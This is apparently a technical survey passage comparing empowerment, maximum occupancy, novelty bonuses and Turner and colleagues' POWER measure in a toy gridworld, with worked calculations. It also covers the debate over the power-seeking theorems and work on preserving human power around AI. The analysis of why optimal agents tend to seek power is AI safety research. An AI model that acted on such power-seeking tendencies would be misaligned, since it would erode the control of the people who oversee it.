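The integral runs over paths, $X$ is the present state, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, and $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. In the simulations, a particle moved to the centre of its box, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there. A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc inside. Two discs in separate compartments together pulled a string to bring an object within reach.

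In the three-branch world, an agent that moves at random has a causal path entropy of 2 bits at Hub, 1 at Fork and 0 at Passage, the same as the one-step empowerment of those states. But empowerment measures what the agent can bring about by choice, while causal path entropy measures where random motion might take it.

In *Comment*, Kappen (2013) disputed that the force could explain the simulations. For a process without memory, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. If the random jolts are equally strong everywhere, each step contributes the same amount, so the total is the same for all starting states and the force is zero. Walls do not change this if the particle bounces off them elastically, as it did in the simulations. Kappen allowed that hidden variables might explain the two puzzles with discs, but not the particle or the pole.

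The objection does not apply to the three-branch world, where the number of possible moves differs from state to state. But it does mean that path entropy can rank states only if their randomness differs, and it leaves unclear what drove the best-known demonstrations. The idea is still in use in *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025), which describes populations of simple agents that follow the gradient of causal path entropy and form spatial patterns.

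### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed an agent that generates the variety itself. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the value of a state is the discounted sum of the entropies that the agent's behaviour will produce from there on:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

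The term with weight $\alpha$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. The term with weight $\beta$ is the entropy of the next state once the action is known, which in a deterministic world is zero. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left[\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V^*(s')\Big)\right]$$

and $V^*(s)$ is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the sum of these terms over all actions.

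With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ and entropy in bits, a room has value 0 because the agent has nothing left to choose there. Hub has value 2, Fork 1 and Passage 0. The value of Start is $\log_2(4^\gamma+2^\gamma+1)$, which equals its discounted empowerment. The probabilities behind the two results are also the same, but empowerment uses them only to score the state, while a maximum occupancy agent acts on them. At $\gamma=0.9$ it goes from Start to Hub 55 per cent of the time, Fork 29 per cent and Passage 16 per cent.

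The two measures no longer match if some actions are redundant. Adding a second button for Fork's left door raises Fork's occupancy value from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, since the agent can vary which button it presses, but Fork's empowerment stays at 1 bit. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also warn against a common variant in reinforcement learning that measures the policy's entropy relative to a default policy. If the default policy chooses evenly among actions, this subtracts the logarithm of the number of actions, so Hub, Fork and Passage would all be worth 0.

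If waiting is allowed, the one-step empowerment agent stays in Hub forever, while a maximum occupancy agent eventually leaves. At $\gamma=0.9$, the maximum occupancy agent waits there with a probability of about 76 per cent at each step and otherwise leaves through a random door.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found a similar contrast in their simulations. In a grid of four rooms with food in the corners, each agent used energy at every step and had to eat to keep moving. The maximum occupancy agent visited all four rooms and went straight to food when its energy was low. The empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. When balancing a pole on a cart, the empowerment agent kept the pole near upright, while the maximum occupancy agent swung it from side to side without dropping it.

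This apparent purpose depends on the world containing something like death. In an open space without limits on energy, the principle produces a random walk. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the principle contains an implicit survival instinct, which comes from how the modeller divides the system into actions and states. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the principle to agents that receive only noisy observations and must infer their state.

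### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

A coverage bonus depends on where the agent has already been. The classic form is

$$r^{+}(s)=\frac{c}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state so far, including the present one, and $c$ is a constant. With $c=1$, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root has a statistical motive. The error of an average over $N$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the bonus tracks how much the agent still has to learn about the state.

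In a large world, an agent may never see exactly the same state twice, and a simple count would always be 1. A pseudo-count gets around this with a model that estimates how probable each observation is. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model gives an observation before training on it, and $\rho'$ the probability just afterwards. If these were true frequencies, $\rho$ would be $N/n$ and $\rho'$ would be $(N+1)/(n+1)$, with $n$ the total number of observations. Solving the two equations for $N$ gives

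$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297, for example, the pseudo-count is 2. An observation that resembles many earlier ones barely changes the model, so it has a high pseudo-count and earns a small bonus.

Another kind of bonus uses the agent's errors of prediction. The agent trains a model $f$ to predict the next state and receives the squared error as a reward:

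$$r^{+}(s_t,a_t)=\lVert f(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

In a predictable world, this reward falls towards zero as the model improves.

A designer can also reward even coverage directly by maximising the entropy of the occupancy measure, $H(d^\pi)=-\sum_s d^\pi(s)\log_2 d^\pi(s)$. In effect, the agent receives a reward of $-\log_2 d^\pi(s)$ in each state, which is larger the less often it visits that state.

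### Holding options and using them

An agent at Start that maximises the one-step option count of its next state always goes to Hub. Compare an agent that maximises the entropy of the final room. If $b$ is its distribution over branches and it chooses evenly among the doors behind each, that entropy is

$$H(\text{room})=H(b)+2b_{\text{Hub}}+b_{\text{Fork}}$$

Always going to Hub gives 2 bits of entropy, and choosing each branch a third of the time gives 2.58. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains that entropy in a branching tree is highest when every final path is equally probable. Each of the seven rooms must therefore have probability 1/7, so the agent goes to Hub with probability 4/7, to Fork with 2/7 and to Passage with 1/7. This gives $\log_2 7$, or 2.81 bits. A maximum occupancy agent approaches the same proportions as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

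An agent that always heads for the room with the fewest visits also reaches these proportions, and it visits all seven rooms in seven episodes. The entropy maximiser has no memory of earlier episodes, so it needs about 18 episodes on average to visit every room.

Which behaviour is more useful depends on when the agent learns its task. If it learns the task just after leaving Start, the agent that always goes to Hub has the best room within reach 57 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the entropy maximiser. But if the agent first has to find out what the rooms contain, always going to Hub leaves three of them unexplored.

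Hub's option count is 4 no matter how often the agent has visited it. Aubret and colleagues describe an extrinsic reward as a static function that does not depend on the agent's earlier experience, and an option count is static in the same way, although nobody has set a task. A critic can learn stable estimates of it because, unlike a novelty bonus, it does not change while the critic learns. Once the agent has visited Hub four times as often as Passage, Hub's own visit bonus is half that of Passage, even though Hub has four times as many doors. Novelty bonuses can lead an agent to discover useful states, but they do not measure how useful a state is.

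### What noise does to each measure

Suppose a lottery picks the room at Fork, regardless of which of two buttons the agent presses. Fork then has zero empowerment, but its option count is still 2 because both rooms remain possible. Its graded count at $\gamma_r=1$ falls from 2 to 1 because the agent can reach each room with probability one half.

The entropy over the two rooms does not change, so an agent that maximises the entropy of the final room goes to Fork as often as before. If the lottery were among eight rooms, this agent would go to Fork 8 times out of 13. An agent that maximises its one-step option count would always go there.

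For a maximum occupancy agent with $\alpha=1$, the useless buttons still provide 1 bit of action entropy, and the random outcome adds $\beta$ bits. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms in their grid noisy, so that the agent jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. Agents with a larger $\beta$ spent more time in that room. A larger $\gamma$ reduced the attraction, because agents that looked further ahead avoided places where they could not reliably get food. In the cart-pole environment, an agent with $\beta=0$ spent less time in a noisy half of the track as the noise increased.

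Randomness causes the most trouble for prediction-error rewards. With the two rooms written as 0 and 1, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25. A reward based on visit counts fades here because the same two rooms recur, but it persists on a screen of random static, where every picture is new and a simple count never rises above 1.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, still lists getting stuck at a source of noise as a characteristic failure of agents that seek prediction error. Empowerment protects against this failure, but an agent that seeks empowerment may keep flipping a switch with many settings because the switch is so easy to control. Belikov doubts that a better reward can solve this and proposes limiting the agent's energy, so that it has to leave the switch to recharge. He suggests this as an experiment but reports no results.

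| Measure | What it rewards | Does it fade with visits? | Outcomes that nobody controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option count | Being where many states are within reach | No | Count in full |
| Graded count (summed reachability) | The same, with less credit for distant or unlikely states | No | Count in part |
| Reachability and attainable-utility penalties | Not changing what is achievable | No | Cost nothing if they would have happened without the agent, given an inaction baseline |
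| Empowerment | Reliable control over many outcomes | No | Add nothing |
| Causal path entropy | Being where random motion can take many paths | No | Necessary: without randomness there is no force |
| Maximum occupancy | Acting in varied ways and staying able to | No | Attractive if $\beta>0$, unless they threaten survival |
| Visit-count bonus | Going where the agent has seldom been | Yes | Fade if they recur, but not if each one is new |
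| Prediction error | Meeting what the agent cannot yet predict | Yes, where the world is predictable | Keep paying indefinitely |
| State entropy | Spreading visits evenly | Falls in states visited often and rises in neglected ones | Count as coverage |

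## Average optimal value and how it relates to empowerment

Empowerment and option counts don't depend on reward. Another way to score a state is to average its optimal value over many randomly drawn reward functions. Turner and colleagues base this measure on a view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A state's optimal value measures how well an agent can pursue one goal from there, so the average measures how well it can pursue goals in general.

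### POWER

The plain average of optimal value has two faults. First, it includes reward that the agent is already collecting. In the three-branch world with $\gamma=0.9$, the average is 7.2 for Hub, 6 for Fork, 5 for a room and 4.5 for Passage, so a room scores higher than Passage even though neither offers a choice. Second, the average grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, Hub's average is 79.2, although Hub still has the same four doors.

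Turner and colleagues correct both faults in the measure they call POWER:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the reward distribution. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The rewards that remain have weights $\gamma,\gamma^2,\gamma^3$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front turns the sum into a weighted average. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an agent can expect from the next step on, if it learns the reward function now and acts optimally. (Turner and colleagues also define a version for agents that do not act optimally.)

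An agent at Hub that knows its task collects the best of four uniform draws. The chance that $k$ draws all fall below $x$ is $x^k$, so the best of them averages

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^k)\,dx=\frac{k}{k+1}$$

This gives Hub a POWER of 4/5, Fork 2/3 and Passage 1/2 at every discount factor. A room also scores 1/2.

Unlike the frequency of 4/7, these figures show how much an agent loses by choosing a branch before it knows its task. If it knew its task at Start, it could go to the best of the seven rooms, for an average reward of 7/8. Having to choose a branch first lowers that average by 0.075 if it goes to Hub, 0.21 if it goes to Fork and 0.375 if it goes to Passage.

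Start has a POWER of $\tfrac78\gamma$, because the agent earns nothing on the step it spends in Hub, Fork or Passage. At $\gamma=0.9$ this is 0.79, just below Hub's, and Start's POWER exceeds Hub's only when $\gamma$ is above 0.914. Start's discounted empowerment overtakes Hub's at a $\gamma$ of about 0.38. For discount factors between 0.38 and 0.914, POWER therefore ranks Hub higher, while discounted empowerment ranks Start higher.

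POWER also depends on whether the agent can stay in the states it reaches. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay in its current state or step to a neighbouring state that sends it straight back. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step. The POWER of the first state is then $(\tfrac23+\tfrac12\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, or 0.59 at $\gamma=0.9$. It would be 2/3 if the agent could stay in either state.

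When the agent can undo its moves, a long horizon makes POWER nearly the same everywhere. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. A very small gridworld shows the effect. Take a corridor of three cells, each with an independent uniform reward, in which the agent may stay or step to an adjacent cell. Every cell is within one step of the middle, so the middle has a POWER of 3/4 at every discount factor. From an end cell, the far end is two steps away, and POWER works out as

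$$\frac34-\frac{(1-\gamma)(2+\gamma)}{24}$$

The middle's lead in average optimal value is 0.083 when $\gamma$ is close to 0, 0.012 at $\gamma=0.9$ and only 0.001 at $\gamma=0.99$. Empowerment also differs less between states over long horizons, as in the ten-by-ten maze.

### The set behind both measures

Let $\mathcal P(s)$ be the set of occupancies available from a state, counted from the next step on and scaled to add up to one. It is a single point for Passage, a line segment for Fork and a solid with four corners for Hub. Because optimal value is a maximum over the available occupancies, POWER depends on the environment only through this set:

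$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{d\in\mathcal P(s)}\sum_{s'}d(s')\,r(s')\Big]$$

Each reward function defines a direction, and the maximum measures how far the set extends in that direction. POWER averages this extent over the reward distribution.

Empowerment measures the size of the same set in another way. Ji and colleagues prove that

$$\mathfrak E(s)=\min_q\max_{d\in\mathcal P(s)}\sum_{s'}d(s')\log_2\frac{d(s')}{q(s')}$$

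The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $d$ from $q$, the same distance in bits that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm calculates for each action. The formula looks for a central distribution $q$ whose distance to the farthest member of the set is as small as possible. That distance is the set's information radius, and it equals the empowerment. (Ji and colleagues count the present state as part of the future, which multiplies Hub's 2 bits by $\gamma$, but the result holds either way.)

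At Hub, the centre gives each room a probability of 1/4, and each door is 2 bits from it. Any other centre would give some room less than 1/4 and so would be more than 2 bits from that room's door. At Start with $\gamma=0.9$, the centre gives Hub, Fork and Passage 55, 29 and 16 per cent of the branch probability, and all seven routes are 2.67 bits from it.

Ji and colleagues also express empowerment in terms of time. An agent that opens Hub's doors at random needs four attempts on average to find a particular room, while an agent that commits to the right door needs one. The difference between the base-2 logarithms of 4 and 1 is 2 bits. This helps explain why bottlenecks have high empowerment, since committing to a direction there saves many attempts. In a gridworld divided by a wall with an opening in one corner, empowerment was highest in the middles of the two halves at $\gamma=0.5$ and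 at the opening at $\gamma=0.95$.

The central state can be away from the middle of the map. In another gridworld, a key at the end of a corridor gave access to otherwise closed cells. An agent rewarded with potential empowerment fetched the key before going to the middle of the room.

The information radius of a set depends only on the points farthest from its centre. Suppose a state has two buttons, each of which opens its own room 90 per cent of the time and otherwise drops the agent into a cellar. The state's empowerment is 0.9 bits. Now add a third button that leads to each room 40 per cent of the time and to the cellar 20 per cent of the time. Its outcome distribution is only 0.06 bits from the centre, so empowerment doesn't change. But any mix of the first two buttons leads to the cellar only 10 per cent of the time, so the third button doubles the agent's expected reward when only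 the cellar gives reward. POWER therefore increases.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, show that large worlds can have very many such neglected corners. They study algorithms that learn skills by maximising mutual information. Every skill these algorithms learn is optimal for some reward function, but under a mild condition the number of distinct skills cannot exceed the number of states. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 11 states and 4 actions, an algorithm would learn at most 11 distinct skills, while there could be up to 4.2 million corners.

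### When every measure must agree

We can also compare states by their sets of occupancies, without a reward distribution. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) does this to study how much control people lose when they come to rely on an AI that can only give advice. In its dominance order, one state is at least as powerful as another if its set of occupancies contains the other's.

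One state's set of achievable occupancies contains another's exactly when the first state's optimal value is at least as high under every reward function. If the first set contains the second, the maximum over it cannot be lower. Conversely, suppose the second state allows some occupancy that the first does not. Because the first set is convex, some reward function scores this occupancy above everything in the first set, so the second state has a higher optimal value under that reward function.

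Suppose the three-branch world also had an Annex with doors to two of Hub's four rooms. Hub's set of future occupancies would include all of Annex's, so Hub would score at least as high on any measure that never falls when the set grows. Empowerment, POWER and the option count are all such measures, though two states can tie on one and differ on another, as the third button showed. Two such measures can rank a pair of states in opposite orders only if neither state's set contains the other's. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy but housebound person and a poor but mobile one, each of whom can do things the other cannot.

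The dominance order leaves many pairs of states unranked. Hub and Fork lead to different rooms, and Fork had the higher optimal value in the single task from the background section, so neither dominates the other. Under Oberman's own definition, which includes the present state and action, no two different states in the same world are comparable. In an occupancy over states and actions, the flow out of a state exceeds the discounted flow into it only at the state where the agent began, so two starting states cannot produce the same occupancy.

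Oberman uses the order to compare the same person in the same situation at different levels of reliance on the AI's advice. If the AI can recommend anything the person could have done alone, relying on it more never raises the value the person can guarantee, whatever the person wants.

Hub still scores higher than Fork on all the measures because of symmetry. Fork's set fits inside Hub's if we rename Fork's two rooms as two of Hub's. Turner and colleagues base their main results on renamed copies of this kind. Any measure that never falls when the set grows, and that doesn't depend on the names of states, must give Hub at least as high a score as Fork. Empowerment and option counts never depend on names, but POWER is independent of them only if the reward distribution stays the same when rooms are swapped.

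### Theorems linking empowerment to reward

In their 2013 overview, Salge and co-authors proposed that empowerment gives an agent a motivation that is useful for many goals without depending on any one of them. Several later theorems support versions of this claim under considerably different assumptions.

The simplest result is in Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which proposes a measure of human power as an objective for AI systems. If $V(g)$ is the probability that a person achieves goal $g$ when trying to, the person's power is

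$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}$$

where the exponent $\zeta$ controls how much the measure favours reliable outcomes. Heitzig and Potham show that empowerment never exceeds $W$ under four conditions: there is one decision and one decision-maker, each possible outcome is a goal, the person is fully rational, and $\zeta=1$. This can be derived in one line:

$$I(A;S')\le\sum_{s'}q(s')\log_2\frac{\max_a p(s'\mid a)}{q(s')}\le\log_2\sum_{s'}\max_a p(s'\mid a)$$

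The first step replaces each outcome's probability with the highest probability that any action gives it. The second uses the fact that an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. The argument also holds when the decision is an action sequence or a skill.

The sum on the right is the graded option count from the previous section at $\gamma_r=1$, restricted to final outcomes. It is proportional to POWER for a reward distribution that gives reward 1 in a single room chosen at random. In the three-branch world, POWER under that distribution is 4/7 for Hub, 2/7 for Fork and 1/7 for Passage. Multiplying these by 7, the number of rooms, gives sums of 4, 2 and 1. The logarithms of these sums equal the empowerment of the three states. If Fork's doors fail 10 per cent of the time, its bound is 0.85 bits and its empowerment is 0.53 bits.

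If a state has $n$ bits of empowerment, the agent's best chances of reaching each possible outcome add up to at least $2^n$. This guarantee is strong, but it treats every outcome as a goal and weights them all equally. Heitzig and Potham consider single-state goals too specific for complex environments. They also prefer $\zeta=2$, which assigns more power to a person who can choose between two certain outcomes than to one who can choose between two coin tosses with four possible results in total. For $\zeta$ above 1, $W$ is an upper bound only on a version of empowerment that subtracts a penalty for unpredictable outcomes.

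Ji and colleagues prove a bound for a much wider range of reward functions. They draw an independent reward for each state from a normal distribution with mean 0. The agent then learns the rewards and chooses the best of its skills, and $J(s)$ is the average reward it obtains. For any set of skills,

$$J(s)\ge\frac{I(Z;S_+\mid S_0=s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx 0.8$$

with the mutual information in nats, where 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. If the skills include every corner of the set, $J$ is POWER with normally distributed rewards.

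The proof first notes that the best skill does at least as well as the better of one particular skill and the average of all skills. Because rewards have mean 0, the expected gain from this choice is half the average size of the gap between their values, which depends on how far the skill's occupancy is from the average one. The proof then shows that mutual information is at most $c$ times the typical size of those distances. Skills that are easy to tell apart must therefore have different occupancies, so the agent gains on average from choosing between them.

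In the three-branch world, with the reward variance set to the number of states (11), as in the theorem's standard case, the guarantee is 0.69 for Hub, 0.34 for Fork and 0 for Passage. The actual values are 3.41, 1.87 and 0. The ranking is correct, but the guarantee is only about a fifth of the actual value for both Hub and Fork. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the guarantee was closest to the actual value when the agent had strong control over a few outcomes, and it loosened as the number of outcomes grew.

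A lower bound of this kind does not imply that the state with more empowerment has higher POWER. Ji and colleagues compare a state with two reliable outcomes to one with three less reliable outcomes. For example, one state might have two doors that never fail, and another might have three doors that each lead to the intended room 80 per cent of the time and to each of the other two 10 per cent of the time. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. But with uniform rewards, POWER is 0.667 for the first and 0.675 for the second, because the second offers a third room that might be the best.

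The guarantee also fails when nearby states have similar rewards. Ji and colleagues construct worlds in which all the agent's destinations lie within a small ball. Suppose the agent can reach any of 1,024 distinguishable destinations within one centimetre of a point. It then has up to 10 bits of empowerment, and this can grow without limit as the destinations become more finely spaced. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, choosing among the destinations can raise the agent's reward by at most 0.02. The theorem for separate states avoids this problem only because its states have independent rewards, however close together they are. In many physical tasks, such as placing a cup on a table, a movement of a millimetre makes almost no difference.

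Uneven reward distributions cause a similar problem. If some combinations of rewards vary more than others, Ji and colleagues' guarantee shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the least variable combination, and it is zero if that combination never varies. For any amount of mutual information, they construct examples in which knowing the reward does not help the agent. Similarly, in the three-branch world, if Hub's four rooms always give the same reward as each other, Hub still has 2 bits of empowerment, but its POWER drops to 1/2, below Fork's 2/3.

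Eysenbach and colleagues analyse the worst case instead of the average. In their model, the agent starts with some mix of behaviours, an adversary chooses a reward function, and the agent then changes its behaviour. The agent's loss is the reward it still misses compared with the best policy, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its new occupancy and its old one. The starting mix that minimises the worst-case loss is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information, and this minimum loss equals the maximum mutual information.

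At Hub, the best starting mix uses each of the four doors a quarter of the time. An adversary can put a large reward behind one door, and switching to that door completely takes 2 bits. If the agent had instead used one door 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time, the adversary could put the reward behind one of the less-used doors, and switching to it completely would take 3.32 bits.

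This result supports learning skills this way as preparation for an unknown task, but it does not show that empowered states are better. The worst-case loss rises with empowerment, from 0 at Passage to 1 bit at Fork and 2 bits at Hub, because the theorem measures missed reward against the best available from the same state, and an agent with only one option cannot miss any. The theorem also idealises adaptation. Eysenbach and colleagues note that it assumes the agent can adjust its occupancy directly, without first exploring to learn how changing its policy changes where it goes.

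*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) applies the idea to a robot that helps a person by increasing the person's empowerment. It assumes that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states and that the person usually chooses better actions, with a parameter $\beta$ for how reliably. For a sufficiently long horizon, the theorem states

$$\sqrt{\mathcal E}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

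where $\mathcal E$ is the discounted sum of the effective empowerment of the person's actions, $J$ is the person's average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $e\approx2.72$.

The guarantee weakens as the person becomes more rational. If $\mathcal E$ is 2 nats and $\beta$ is 100, the theorem only implies that $J$ is at least 0.04. More importantly, the proof relies on the future state becoming independent of the person's action in the long run, given the person's goal and the robot's policy. The action then carries information about the future only by revealing the goal, so in this limit $\mathcal E$ measures how clearly people's actions show what they want rather than how much control those actions give them.

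As stated, the theorem assumes only that some pair of policies can reach every state, which is true from Start in the three-branch world. But an agent's first move there permanently limits where it can end up, so the effects of that move never wear off. The proof covers only worlds where the effects of a choice eventually wear off, and keeping options open matters least in those worlds.

### The choice of reward distribution

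The strongest link, from Heitzig and Potham, and the broadest, from Ji and colleagues, both rely on a reward distribution that treats every outcome alike. POWER always requires choosing a reward distribution. Oberman calls this requirement the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems and attributes the criticism to the philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney, who argue that the theorems' conclusions come from the reward distribution.

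The table shows how POWER changes in the three-branch world when only the reward distribution changes.

| Rewards of the rooms | Passage | Fork | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Independent, 1 with a probability of 1 per cent, otherwise 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| One uniform draw shared by all rooms | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uniform as in the first row, but between 0 and 2 in Passage's room | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

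If rewards are rare, a state's POWER is almost proportional to its number of doors. If all the rooms give the same reward, having more options adds no value, and the three states have equal POWER. Passage has more POWER than Hub once the upper limit for its room's reward exceeds 1.6. None of these changes to the reward distribution affects any state's doors, option count or empowerment.

Oberman also objects that POWER mixes control with luck. Passage has a POWER of 1/2 because the average room has a reward of 1/2, even though an agent there cannot influence anything. Subtracting the reward of an agent that picks doors at random removes the luck and leaves 0.30 for Hub, 0.17 for Fork and 0 for Passage. Using rewards with mean 0, as Ji and colleagues do, has the same effect in this world. But the result still depends on how the rewards vary.

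Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the reward distribution, but reply that a larger set of options has more POWER for most distributions. By "most" they mean that if you rename the states in any distribution in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting distributions give the larger set more POWER as give it less. This holds even if the starting distribution puts all its probability on a single reward function. For example, if the only reward is in Passage's room, renaming can move it to any of the seven rooms. Hub has more POWER than Fork in four of these cases, less in two, and the same in one.

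The reply shows that Hub's advantage does not depend on a particular choice of distribution, such as the uniform one, but it does not show that Hub is better for the tasks an agent will actually receive. Designers choose rewards for reasons, such as wanting a robot to fetch things from Passage's room, rather than picking one of seven renamings at random. Counting all renamings equally means assuming that the names carry no information about reward. The assumption is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the task, but the critics question it. If the tasks come from a known source, one can avoid the problem by averaging over those tasks.

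Oberman avoids the distribution by using the dominance order, but this order leaves many states unranked. To get a single number, the paper then uses the person's utility function from before the AI began giving advice. This works for someone who already has goals, but an agent waiting for its first task has no such function.

Switching to empowerment does not avoid the choice of reward distribution either. Suppose the rooms' rewards are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. The expected best of $k$ such draws is $\ln k$ plus a constant of about 0.58. Gumbel rewards are unbounded, which Turner and colleagues do not allow, but the formula for POWER still gives finite values of 0.58 for Passage, 1.27 for Fork and 1.96 for Hub. Subtracting the constant gives the three states' empowerment in nats. In a world like this one, where every door leads reliably to a different permanent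 room, ranking states by expected empowerment is the same as ranking them by average optimal value under Gumbel rewards. Ranking them by option count is close to ranking them by average optimal value when rewards are very rare. Both measures therefore rank states as some reward distribution would, even if nobody specified one.

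## Where empowerment and average optimal value choose differently

In the three-branch world, an agent that seeks empowerment and an agent that seeks POWER both go to Hub. They can choose differently when the number of options the agent gets depends on chance, when doors are unreliable, or when the agent controls things that no task depends on.

Comparing the two agents requires a rule for turning scores into actions. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if the POWER of the next state is at least as high on average. Klyubin and colleagues' pole-balancing agent used empowerment to choose actions in the same way. Each of the two agents therefore picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average score over the possible next states. Rewards are again independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, unless another distribution is named.

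### Gambling with options

In an invented example, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a landing with three rooms. The right door leads to a landing with either sixteen rooms or one, depending on a coin toss. Once on the landing, the agent learns its task, picks a room and stays there permanently.

The left door offers $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits of empowerment. The right door offers 4 bits or 0 bits with equal probability, an average of 2, so the empowerment agent takes the right door. The POWER of the three-room landing behind the left door is 0.75. The two possible landings behind the right door have a POWER of 16/17 and 1/2, an average of 0.72, so the POWER agent takes the left door.

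Doubling the number of rooms always adds one bit of empowerment. Going from one room to two raises POWER from 0.50 to 0.67, but going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.89 to 0.94, because no room can give a reward above 1. The gamble can never win on POWER, since its average would be just under 0.75 even if the large landing had a million rooms. The empowerment agent gambles once the large landing has ten rooms.

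One can also ask how many certain rooms would be as good as the gamble.

| Measure | Three certain rooms | The gamble | Certain rooms worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option count | 3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Empowerment | 1.58 bits | 2 bits | 4 |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.75 | 0.72 | 2.6 |
| POWER, each room has reward 1 with a probability of 1 per cent, otherwise 0 | 0.030 | 0.079 | 8.2 |

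The last row shows that POWER isn't inherently cautious. If rewards are rare, a POWER agent gambles too, because it needs as many rooms as it can get. Under the unbounded Gumbel rewards from the previous section, it would make the same choice as the empowerment agent. Whether the two agents choose differently therefore depends on how much better the best of many rooms is likely to be than the best of a few. A sixteenth option may help a lot when screening chemicals for a new drug, but it helps little when looking for a clean cup.

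Neither agent treats death as worse than reaching a landing with one room. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death, and argue that seeking empowerment therefore makes an agent avoid dying. But a dead agent scores 0 bits, the same as an agent on a one-room landing. An agent that looks only at the empowerment of the next state would choose an even chance of death or a ten-room landing over a certain three-room landing. POWER assigns a permanent dead state the average reward of 1/2, the same as a single room.

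### What noise costs

A 10 per cent chance of entering the wrong room lowers Fork's empowerment from 1 bit to 0.53, a loss of 47 per cent. The same fault has a smaller effect on POWER. The agent gets the better room 90 per cent of the time and the worse one 10 per cent of the time, so Fork's POWER is $0.9\times\tfrac23+0.1\times\tfrac13=0.633$. An agent that picked at random would average 0.5, so the benefit of having a choice falls from 0.167 to 0.133, a loss of 20 per cent.

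As moves fail more often, the benefit in reward falls linearly and reaches zero when half of them fail. Empowerment falls much faster at first. When 1 per cent of moves fail, Fork loses 8 per cent of its empowerment and 2 per cent of the benefit in reward. When 25 per cent fail, it loses 81 per cent of its empowerment and 50 per cent of the benefit.

Much of the loss in bits arises because an observer can't tell from the room alone whether the move succeeded. Suppose Fork's failed moves led to a cellar instead. An observer who found the agent in the cellar would know that the move had failed, and one who found it in a room would know which room it had aimed for. Fork would then have 0.9 bits and a POWER of 0.65, and both losses would be 10 per cent.

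Empowerment and POWER treat noise differently, so they can lead an agent to different branches. Suppose Fork works perfectly but a quarter of the moves at Hub end in one of the three rooms the agent didn't choose. Hub's empowerment is then 0.79 bits and Fork's is 1 bit, so the empowerment agent goes to Fork. Hub's POWER is 0.70 and Fork's is 0.67, so the POWER agent goes to Hub. The two agents disagree whenever Hub's failure rate is between about 19 and 33 per cent.

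In an example from Ji and colleagues, two reliable targets have more empowerment, but three less reliable ones are better for adapting to rewards. This result depends on how they scale the rewards. Each of the three less reliable actions reaches its own target 23 times out of 30. They give each target a reward variance equal to the number of targets, so rewards vary more in the three-target case. They chose this scaling so that dividing one state into several equivalent ones would not change the distribution of total reward. If both cases used the same uniform rewards, POWER would be 0.6625 for the three targets and 0.6667 for the pair, so it would agree with empowerment. The two measures would disagree if each of the three actions reached its own target between about 78 and 90 per cent of the time. The pair scores higher on both measures below that range, and the three targets score higher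 on both above it.

### Horizons and whole paths

Turner and colleagues object that $n$-step empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores the agent's discount factor. In their small example environment, a state's empowerment depends on whether $n$ is odd or even, so it does not converge as $n$ grows.

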